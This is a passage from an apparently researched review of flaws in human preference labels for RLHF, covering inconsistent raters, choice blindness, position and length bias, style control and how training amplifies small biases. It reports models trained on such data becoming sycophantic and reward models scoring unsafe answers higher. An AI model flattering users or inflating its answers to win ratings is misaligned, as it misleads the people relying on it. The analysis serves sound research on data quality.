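| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion and responds only because the task requires it. | Repeat the item later. The response varies widely, although the content gives no plausible reason for a preference. |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. | Ask an equivalent question in different words. The response changes with the wording. |
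| Measurement artifact | The task has failed, for example because the rater misread an answer or understood a criterion differently from other raters. | Look for illogical responses to clear-cut content, and check whether groups of raters interpret the same item differently. |
| Genuine preference | The response reflects the rater's values or tastes. | The response is stable over time and across wordings, fits the rater's related views and predicts their behaviour. |

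The tests do not separate the categories cleanly. Like a non-attitude, a preference formed on the spot may change when the item is repeated, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repetition alone cannot distinguish the two. Repetition also fails to identify a rater who consistently applies an unusual idea of "helpful".

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the categories to two existing datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale rather than paired choices. A rating can change without changing which answer the rater would choose. Someone who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 the next would still prefer it to another answer they score 40 both times.

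An analysis of PRISM, in which people rated answers from language models, found 44 cases where the same person had given the same answer to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. Of these, 25 (57%) were classified as non-attitudes, including a friendly reply to "Hello" that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 (32%) were classified as constructed preferences, such as one person's scores of 87 and then 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Four (9%) were classified as measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt, and one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

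The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% is not the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. The paper also does not establish how common such inconsistency is. Its main text reports that ratings of near-identical content in PRISM differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of cases, but a robustness check puts the figure at about 55%.

The split between categories also depends on the coders' judgment. They considered the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because of how they defined that category.

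The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. It has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs that made the same request in different words, and found three. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person had rated both versions, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters may not have agreed, since on average they scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other.

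In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of cases, a rater scored the prompt judged less harmful more than 15 points higher, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of non-attitudes.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated how inconsistent raters affect the final labels in PluriHarms. When each prompt had a small group of raters, removing the less consistent ones changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on whether a prompt was harmful.

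Here "inconsistent" refers to how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, not to whether they gave different scores to a repeated prompt. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

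This measure can make careful raters look inconsistent. A rater who separates mild from severe requests about self-harm will give more varied ratings within that theme than one who rates them all 95. This may help explain why the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Removing the other half leaves a stricter group, so some verdicts will change. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

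Developers could not easily screen out these raters in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### Whether inattention explains the results

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters were not paying attention. They point out that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters still judged unambiguous prompts sensibly. Inattention should have affected those prompts too, not just the reworded ones.

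The results for individual pairs support this reply. Two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives produced differences of more than 30 points in only 5% of cases, compared with 22% for a pair about security research and 24% for the reactor pair. If random lapses were the main cause, the rates should have been more similar. But the higher rates may reflect uncertainty about technical subjects or real differences between the prompts, rather than a response to superficial wording.

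Their reply for PRISM is weaker. They argue that inattention would not produce non-attitudes on generic content and constructed preferences on value-laden content. But the coders used the content to assign those categories, so the pattern is not independent evidence against inattention. Inattention may still plausibly explain some of the 44 cases, and the researchers themselves suggest it for the answers that repeated the prompt.

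### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. In the original experiment, participants chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether the same happens when people compare AI answers.

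Fifty people each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. On four trials per person, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants failed to report the swap on 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps.

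In one case, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants may still have had reasons for their original choices. Wu had language models compare each justification with the two answers and checked the results by hand. In 69 cases (34.5%), the justification matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. Only 42 (21%) matched the swapped answer, 71 were too vague to match either, and 18 reported the swap. The 69 justifications suggest that the people who wrote them remembered something about the answer they had chosen and why they liked it, which would be unlikely if they had picked at random.

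Participants also had ordinary reasons for missing a swap. They could no longer see both answers, the texts were unfamiliar, and Wu had excluded only pairs with almost identical wording. Some people may have noticed a swap without reporting it. Nine participants described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards but had reported no swaps during the task.

Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether raters silently notice a swap, because a platform that records only the choice would store the same corrupted label either way. But in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, so the stored label is the rater's original choice. Wu's separate experiments with deliberately corrupted labels test how wrong labels affect a reward model, not how often raters produce them.

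The experiment casts doubt on written justifications as a quality check. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference had to write them, but Wu's participants could write a plausible justification for an answer they had just rejected. Their justifications for swapped answers were similar in length and timing to the genuine ones. A developer could better test whether a choice was stable by showing the rater the same pair again, which Wu leaves for future work.

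## Position bias: the effect of which answer comes first

Showing a rater the same pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, also tests for position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of where or when it appears. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times has chosen a different answer each time.

The evidence on position bias in human raters is limited and mixed. Some studies find almost none, raters in one large dataset chose the second answer slightly more often, and users of a coding tool chose the first of two suggestions 86% of the time. Several of these figures could also reflect differences between the answers or in the effort needed to choose each one.

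### Placement, reading order and loading order

An answer can be first on the screen, first to be read or first to finish loading. People who read English will probably start with the answer on the left or at the top, so they may prefer that answer out of a habit of clicking there or because they read it first. Loading order can differ from both screen position and reading order, because a fast model's answer may be complete on either side while the other is still appearing.

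Loading order is the easiest to control. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) waited until both suggestions were ready before showing either. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that displays both answers as the models write them and adjusts its rankings for loading time. Placement and reading order are harder to separate because raters decide where to look. Software that logs what people read, such as the blurred-text tool in the study by de Langis and colleagues, could separate the two. The human figures below are for placement and include any effect of reading order.

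Position can influence a choice even between identical options. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, described by Wu, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Anyone who inspected the stockings from left to right saw the rightmost pair last, so the result may reflect recency (an advantage for whatever comes last) as much as a preference for the right-hand side. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of how well language models represent demographic groups, survey researchers find recency more often than primacy (an advantage for whatever comes first), but the effects are generally modest.

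### Human measurements

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 41.6% of pairs and the first won 36.5%. The rest averaged out to no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second answer may have made a stronger impression because annotators saw it later, but they could not rule out that stronger models had supplied the second answer more often.

The annotators' separate helpfulness scores were also higher for the second answer more often than for the first (39.3% of pairs versus 33.9%). The second answers may have been better, but position bias could also explain the difference, because the annotators had both answers in front of them when they gave the scores.

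The strength of the preferences is weak evidence for a position bias that matters mainly when two answers are close. The second answer was rated slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, so the second won 56% of the slight preferences but only 52% of the stronger ones. If its advantage came from stronger models filling the second slot, it should have won at least as large a share of the stronger preferences. However, these are averages over several annotators, and the slots may have differed in other ways.

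In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) present a newer dataset in which annotators compared answers in seven languages on five criteria. Excluding ties, they chose the first answer, A, 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. Five models wrote the answers for each prompt, so this preference could again come from differences between models if the better ones appeared more often as A.

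Studies that balance or shuffle positions avoid this problem. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had workers across India compare answers in ten Indian languages, with each model appearing equally often as A and as B. About 2,000 of the comparisons were repeats with the answers swapped. Human verdicts were consistent more than 90% of the time and did not lean towards A or B. But the 30 models varied widely in quality, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Each verdict was also the majority of three workers' votes, which can hide inconsistency in individual workers.

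In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score up to four Japanese translations shown side by side. The researchers shuffled the order and, contrary to their expectations, found very little difference in scores by screen position. The translators had to mark the errors in every translation, so they could not easily stop after the first, as raters who only have to pick a winner can.

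The largest position effect in people comes from Copilot Arena, a code editor extension that shows two suggested completions, one above the other. Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users and randomised which model's suggestion came first. Users chose the first suggestion 86% of the time. Chance differences between the models cannot explain a preference this strong, and neither can loading order, because both suggestions appeared together.

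The first suggestion was also easier to accept, because it took one key (Tab) and the second took two (Shift and Tab). Chi and colleagues doubt that users were pressing Tab by reflex, because the median time to choose was 6 seconds for the first suggestion and 9 seconds for the second. But 6 seconds may be long enough to read one suggestion and accept it. When the two suggestions were similar, users who chose the second took longer, as they would if they were comparing them. Users who chose the first did not, which suggests that many of them never compared the two closely. The 86% figure comes from programmers trying to get on with their work, and paid annotators with written guidelines may behave quite differently.

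Votes on public leaderboards could provide much better evidence. Arena records which model was on the left, but its published formula has no term for voters' general preference for one side. The same is true of the formulas in *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks models in the same way, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French site Compar:IA. Scale AI's model for Showdown includes a constant, which would capture a preference for the left or right. The other sites could estimate this preference by adding a constant to the regression they already run.

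### Position bias as a constant

The simplest way to describe the effect is to add a constant b to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first wins) = σ(Δr + b)

Here Δr is the first answer's score minus the second's. A positive b favours the first answer, a negative b the second, and a b of zero means position has no effect. If the two answers are equally good, the first wins with probability σ(b), so b is the log-odds that the first answer wins.

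In HelpSteer2, the odds favour the second answer by 41.6 to 36.5. If position caused the whole difference, being second was worth as much as a score advantage of ln(41.6 / 36.5), or about 0.13, which is about 23 points on Arena's scale. In Copilot Arena, the odds favour the first suggestion by 86 to 14, and the same calculation gives an advantage of ln(86 / 14), or about 1.8, which is about 315 points.

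The HelpSteer2 estimate assumes that the responses in the two positions came from equally strong models. It also ignores ties, which is harmless in some statistical models. *LLMAdBench*, for example, fits a model with a tie option and an order term that multiplies version A's strength by a constant. The probabilities of A, B and a tie have the same denominator, which cancels when ties are excluded, leaving the formula above. However, this argument does not cover HelpSteer2's ties, because they come from averaging.

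The estimate of b also assumes that the answers in each pair are about equally good. Position changes few choices when one answer is much better, so a stronger bias that affects fewer pairs could produce the same overall preference for one position. If Δr were 2 in half the pairs and −2 in the other half, b would have to be about 0.31 to produce the HelpSteer2 split. That is still far smaller than in Copilot Arena.

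A constant may also be the wrong way to describe position bias. Suppose 72% of Copilot Arena's votes came from users who took the first suggestion without comparing, and the rest from users with no position bias. The first suggestion would still win 86% of the time. The two descriptions differ most when one suggestion is clearly better. If 90% of users would prefer a suggestion on its merits, then averaged over both positions it would win about 79% of votes if the bias is a constant and 61% if it comes from this mix of users.

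### Randomising sides

Most platforms deal with position bias by deciding at random which answer goes first. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A on its merits, so that Δr is 0.405 when A is first. The formula then gives these shares:

| b | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average with random sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.13 | 63.1% | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 35.6% | 57.9% |
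| 2 | 91.7% | 16.9% | 54.3% |

Without randomisation, a b of 2 would make A look either overwhelmingly popular or clearly worse, depending on where it appeared. Randomising the order removes the advantage of position, because the bias then helps each answer as often as it hurts it. A bias of 0.13 barely changes the 60% preference, but a bias of 2 shrinks it to about 54%, because many votes reflect position rather than the answers.

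The same shrinkage affects Copilot Arena's leaderboard. Chi and colleagues randomised the order but fitted the Bradley-Terry model without a constant for position. The best and worst of their ten models differ by 0.22 in score, so the best would win about 55% of votes against the worst. With a constant b of 1.8, the true difference would be about 0.45, and the best model would win about 61% of votes if position had no effect. The bias makes the models look more alike than they are, but the ranking should stay much the same because all the differences shrink.

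If the data record which answer came first, estimating b together with the model scores corrects the size of the differences, but it does not recover the information lost to the bias. When b is 2, an analyst who ignores position needs between five and six times as many votes to show that A is ahead as with unbiased raters. An analyst who estimates b from the whole dataset still needs a little over twice as many.

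Randomisation also matters when the votes train a reward model. A standard reward model is not given an answer's position, so when sides are random, position bias adds noise to the labels. If instead one language model's answers usually came second and raters favoured the second answer, the reward model would learn to favour whatever was typical of that language model's answers.

### Showing each pair in both orders

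Randomising balances positions across many pairs, but a single pair may still have only one label, which position could have decided. Showing every pair in both orders balances the positions within each pair. It also makes the bias visible, because there are four possible outcomes. For the same 60% preference, and assuming that the two choices are independent, the formula gives:

| Outcome | b = 0 | b = 0.13 | b = 2 |
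|---|---|---|---|
| A wins in both orders | 36% | 36% | 15% |
| B wins in both orders | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| The first answer wins both times | 24% | 27% | 76% |
| The second answer wins both times | 24% | 21% | 1% |

Position bias appears as an imbalance between the last two rows. Contradictions alone are not evidence of it, because a 60% preference is weak enough that 48% of these pairs produce a different winner after the swap even with no bias. The ratio of the last two rows is e^(2b) whatever the quality of the answers, so an analyst can estimate b from these counts without assuming that the pairs are evenly matched.

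The ratio of the first two rows is e^(2Δr), which does not depend on b, so counting only the pairs with a consistent winner removes a constant position bias exactly. But when b is 2, this discards about 78% of the pairs. The remaining pairs favour A by 69% to 31%, which exaggerates the original preference because an answer must win in both orders to be counted.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured order bias in crowdworkers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* by how often they chose the same position in both orders. They reported a share of 20% for humans, compared with about 25% for random choices. This does not show that the workers were unbiased, because anyone with a firm preference will choose the same answer both times, which lowers the share. The 20% is also only the larger of the shares for the two positions, and estimating b requires both.

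Each swapped comparison requires a second judgment. If the same rater makes both, they may remember the first and repeat it, which hides the bias. If different raters make them, a contradiction may only mean that they disagree. For ranking models, it will usually be better to randomise sides, estimate b and use the extra judgments for new prompts. Swapping is more useful when the label for each pair matters, or as a check on a sample, such as the 10% of pairs that Watts and colleagues repeated.

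### Comparison with LLM judges

Swapping is easier with LLM judges because they can judge each order separately, with no memory of the other. Their position bias varies widely. Across the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, all released by 2025, the judge chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%, which for a single judge would mean a b of about 0.64. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first position both times in 45.7% of cases, while GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran 29 questions 50 times each and found that the first answer won the majority on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, which is within the range of chance. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at a time, and each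 position produced the top-ranked answer between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias. Position bias can also look like accuracy if the preferred answer always comes first in a test. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a trained evaluator that scored 94.9% on such a test, but when the answers were also shown in the opposite order, it chose the first answer both times for 75.8% of pairs.

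## Preferences for length, formatting and other surface features

Randomising sides addresses position bias because either answer can come first, but it doesn't address preferences for length or formatting, which are the same on either side. If raters favour long answers, models that write at length will win more votes, and reward models trained on those votes will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

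Raters usually choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so it is hard to tell how much of this is length bias, a preference for length beyond what the content justifies.

### How often the longer answer wins

Length has a large effect when one answer is much longer than the other. On Showdown, Scale AI's chat service, an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time in 2025, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Assuming that an answer's side of the screen made no difference, the remaining 13% were ties and the odds favoured the longer answer by 67 to 20, which is an advantage of about 210 points on Arena's scale.

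Gaps this large are unusual. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), Fradkin, Si and Zervas analysed about 257,000 answers shown on Arena in 2024 and 2025. The average answer had 800 tokens, and about nine in ten had fewer than 1,700. So on a site like Arena, two answers can differ by 2,000 tokens only if one of them is among the longest tenth.

The preference for longer answers is weaker when the gap in length is more ordinary. In PRIMEAPE, the seven-language dataset from Mikhailov and colleagues, the two answers differed by 91 words on average. Annotators chose the longer one in 60.2% of comparisons, and LLM judges did so in 64.9% of the same comparisons. On overall quality, the judges favoured the longer answer about as often as the annotators did when the lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 percentage points more often when one answer was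 at least twice as long as the other.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen answers in HH-RLHF were only 2.87 words (16 characters) longer than rejected ones on average, and that most pairs differed little in length. Length may still have influenced the raters, because a preference for short refusals in the harmless dialogues could offset a preference for long explanations in the helpful ones.

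How strongly raters prefer longer answers also depends on who is judging. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model decide which answer in each pair was more verbose, then compared its decisions with the raters' choices. They measured strength, which is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs on which both the model and the rater picked a side. In MultiPref, the strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments, 0.37 in two sets from ordinary crowdworkers, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. Experts may rely less on length because they can assess the content directly. But they still showed most of the preference, so either the longer answers were better on the whole or expertise does little to reduce length bias.

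### How style control works

Leaderboards try to remove these effects with a method called style control, which Arena introduced in August 2024. It starts by measuring how far the two answers in each comparison differ. For length, the measure is

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a d of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Arena calculates similar differences for the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and normalises them all so that their effects are comparable. It then adds them to the Bradley-Terry model:

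P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two language models, and each γ measures how strongly voters favour one of the four features. A logistic regression finds the scores and the γs that best predict the votes. The adjusted leaderboard uses only the scores, which predict how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

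Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.405. If its answers are typically one unit longer on the normalised scale and the length coefficient γ is 0.238, length accounts for 0.238 of the 0.405. The remaining 0.167 is the difference in adjusted scores, so the wordy model would win 54% of votes at equal length.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 extension of the method that added emoji and tone, estimated the length coefficient at 0.238. The other coefficients were much smaller: 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists, 0.014 for bold text and almost zero for emoji. One unit of extra length was worth about 41 points on the leaderboard, more than the 24 points that separated first place from seventh in November 2026.

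Style control can change rankings considerably. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's version for Showdown controls for length, the number of formatting elements and loading time. These are the ranks of five of its models in September 2025 with no control, with each control separately and with all three:

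| Model | No control | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Scale AI ranks each model by counting only the models that are clearly ahead of it, so models can share a rank. The two Gemini models often wrote long answers, and controlling for length lowered their ranks. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text where other models used headings and lists, and it rose four places when formatting was controlled for.

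Answers that took longer to load tended to win more often, even after adjusting for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Slow answers may also be better in ways that the regression does not measure. A model that reasons before it answers takes longer and may make fewer mistakes, so controlling for loading time could remove some of the benefit of reasoning along with any bias. This may partly explain why the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh.

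### Whether length stands in for content

The same problem affects length. The regression uses the variation in length among each model's answers to separate the model's strength from its wordiness. If a usually wordy model wins less often when its answers are short, the regression attributes the drop to length. That is correct only if the model's short answers are otherwise as good as its long ones.

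Length and quality are often related. In Arena's example, working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Arena's analysis is observational, so it cannot separate a preference for the extra words from a preference for the reasoning in them. When Arena introduced this analysis, it said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

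The data from Fradkin and colleagues suggest that this could be a serious problem. They had a language model score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Differences between the models' average scores explained only 9% of the variation, and the rest was between answers from the same model. A single score per model therefore cannot capture most of the variation in accuracy. If a model's more accurate answers also tend to be longer, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of accuracy, and style control will penalise models for writing useful material.

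One remedy is to include the quality of each answer in the regression. Fradkin and colleagues modeled Arena votes using the accuracy scores and thirteen measures of style, including length, tables, links and tone. Accuracy mattered most to voters, but style also mattered, and voters differed in their tastes for length and tables. Style is therefore unlikely to be only a stand-in for accuracy. However, when a second language model rescored a sample, the two models agreed on only about 81% of answers, even with scores grouped into three broad bands. An accurate answer can also leave out something the user needed.

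*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) measures content more directly. Its regression includes both the difference in length and the share of each answer's meaning that the other answer does not cover. The other predictors together explain less than half of the variation in length, so the regression can estimate separately how much raters value new material and how much they value additional words.

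An experiment can go further by lengthening an answer without changing whether it is correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*, but they tested reward models rather than people. For each problem, they had a language model make a correct solution more verbose, then paired the original and the longer version with the same incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before the rewrite and 477 after it, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution as often after the rewrite as before it.

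None of the five reward models did. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance with the original solutions but often chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models instead chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The experiment shows that length alone can change a reward model's choice, but it doesn't show how people would judge the same pairs.

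People may also find it harder to spot errors in long answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answer was correct. They had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer of medium length, compared with 31% for a long one and 25% for a short one. A long wrong answer could therefore win a comparison because the rater missed the error, especially if, like many in the study by de Langis and colleagues, they did not read to the end. But participants missed errors even more often in short answers, so this cannot explain a general preference for length. They also judged one answer at a time, and might have found more errors if they had had two to compare.

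### What raters reward in different datasets

Style control can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method that finds features without anyone specifying them in advance. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code.

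The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This restriction encourages each feature to capture one recognisable contrast, such as a list versus a paragraph.

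The features have no names at this stage, so a language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strong and describes how the two answers differ. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the results match the feature's actual values. A logistic regression then estimates how the feature relates to raters' choices, holding the difference in length between the answers constant.

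The results vary widely between datasets. The table includes Community Alignment, in which people chose among answers written to reflect different values, and a collection of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes. The figures are percentage-point changes in win rate.

| Dataset | Raters favoured | Raters disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); avoiding sexual or intimate role-play (−14) |
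| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14); complying with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14); asserting definite opinions (−8) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasising sustainability (−34) |
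| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement instead of practical guidance (+10); slang (+7) | |

Some of these preferences conflict. HH-RLHF's raters disfavoured answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. On Arena, the refusals that lost votes were often appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the winning answer was often unsafe. A developer who combines the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory examples, perhaps without knowing it.

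Other preferences could be misleading outside their original context. In the Community Alignment pairs they examined, Movva and colleagues found that answers often raised sustainability when it had nothing to do with the prompt. Raters who disfavored these answers do not seem to be hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of the dataset's raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to questions about the environment.

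Movva and colleagues report +19 for formatting on Arena, while LMArena's analysis finds tiny coefficients for headers, lists and bold text. LMArena's regression includes a separate score for each language model. The regression used by Movva and colleagues doesn't, so if stronger models also format their answers more, part of their strength will appear as an effect of formatting. LMArena also splits formatting into several related features, which divides the effect among them. The +19 therefore describes how often formatted answers win and doesn't measure how many votes a model would gain by adding headings.

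Movva and colleagues also caution that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. The features capture about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieves, so they leave out part of what raters prefer.

The method can identify which labels carry an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where it must pick the best of several answers. It was right 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance, because it had learned to score unsafe answers higher. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest contrast between refusing and complying, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects such as mathematics. The voters probably meant what they chose, so the researchers were replacing their preference with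 a safety standard rather than correcting mistakes.

People also differ in the formatting they prefer. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs did much worse overall than answers in bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. For them, more formatting makes an answer worse, so controlling for the average effect of formatting will not make the scores reflect their preferences.

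### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Preference labels could encourage it, particularly when people judge answers to their own prompts.

In several datasets, people seemed to prefer encouraging answers. Movva and colleagues found that optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 percentage points in Community Alignment, where raters disfavoured a critical stance. In LMArena's data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers beat negative ones just as often. But these measures concern tone, and a cheerful answer can still tell users that they are wrong. Reddit users also preferred a critical stance, so people do not always reward encouragement.

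Models trained on preference data show sycophancy. Fein and colleagues found it in the reward models they tested, and Findeis and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in 2025 over concerns that it flattered and agreed with users too much. Both cases fit the idea that raters favor answers that agree with them, but other parts of training could also contribute. A direct test would be to show raters two answers of equal quality, one agreeing with a view they had stated and one disagreeing, and count how often each won.

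### Preferred answers and clinical safety

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts look past presentation when safety is at stake. Clinicians compared answers to medical questions and also rated both answers for harmlessness and accuracy. In 46.0% of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician chose an answer they rated no more harmless than the rejected one.

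That figure overstates the conflict, because in 42.0% of comparisons the two answers had the same harmlessness rating and the clinician had to choose on other grounds. The chosen answer was rated more harmless in 54.0% of comparisons and less harmless in only 4.0%, so when the ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. Because ties were so common, a clinician's choice is still weak evidence that an answer is safer. The chosen answer was rated less accurate in 2.1% of comparisons.

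Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predicted the choices. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. The researchers call the first group surface features, but clarity and completeness were the clinicians' own ratings, and completeness concerns content. An answer that omits a warning sign may be unsafe because it is incomplete. The small difference between the scores is therefore poor evidence that presentation mattered more than safety.

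Winning answers were longer than losing ones, but clinicians gave 49.7% of the longer answers a failing harmlessness rating, compared with 22.6% of the shorter ones. Harder cases may have prompted longer answers, so this does not show that length made them less safe. Preference rankings of models can also hide such failures. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for second-place Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the models did not all answer the same questions.

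### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight preference for length in the labels can lead to a trained model that writes much longer answers. The reward model learns to score longer answers a little higher. Training then pushes the language model towards higher scores, and it can keep raising its score by writing more.

The solution to the RLHF objective shows how much a reward for length can lengthen a model's answers. The trained model gives an answer with score r a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for diverging from the original model. Suppose the original model's answer lengths follow a bell curve, and each standard deviation of extra length adds c to the score. If the rest of the score is unrelated to length, the trained model's answer lengths follow the same bell curve, shifted up by c/β standard deviations.

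The value of c comes from the labels. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers a fraction p of the time when they differ by one standard deviation, then c = ln(p / (1 − p)). With β at 0.1, the results are:

| How often raters choose the longer answer | c | Increase in average length (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 2.0 |
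| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 |

With a 52% preference for length, which would be hard to detect in a small dataset, the average answer after training is longer than 79% of the original answers. With a 55% preference, it is longer than about 98% of them. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not help, because it would only measure the preference more precisely.

Real training usually produces a smaller shift because developers tend to stop before reaching the theoretical optimum. A higher β also reduces the shift. Raters may stop rewarding extra length once answers become tedious, and a reward model trained on enough very long answers can then learn to do the same.

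Findeis and colleagues compared answers from a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that appeared on Arena in 2025 with those of the publicly released version on the same prompts. The strength for verbosity was 0.97, meaning the Arena version was more verbose on at least 97% of prompts. It was also more enthusiastic and used more bold text. By comparison, Arena voters' own preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.16 in data from 2024, about what would result if they chose the more verbose answer 58% of the time. The comparison doesn't show how Meta produced the difference, so it is consistent with amplification but doesn't prove it.

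### Why correcting one feature can distort another

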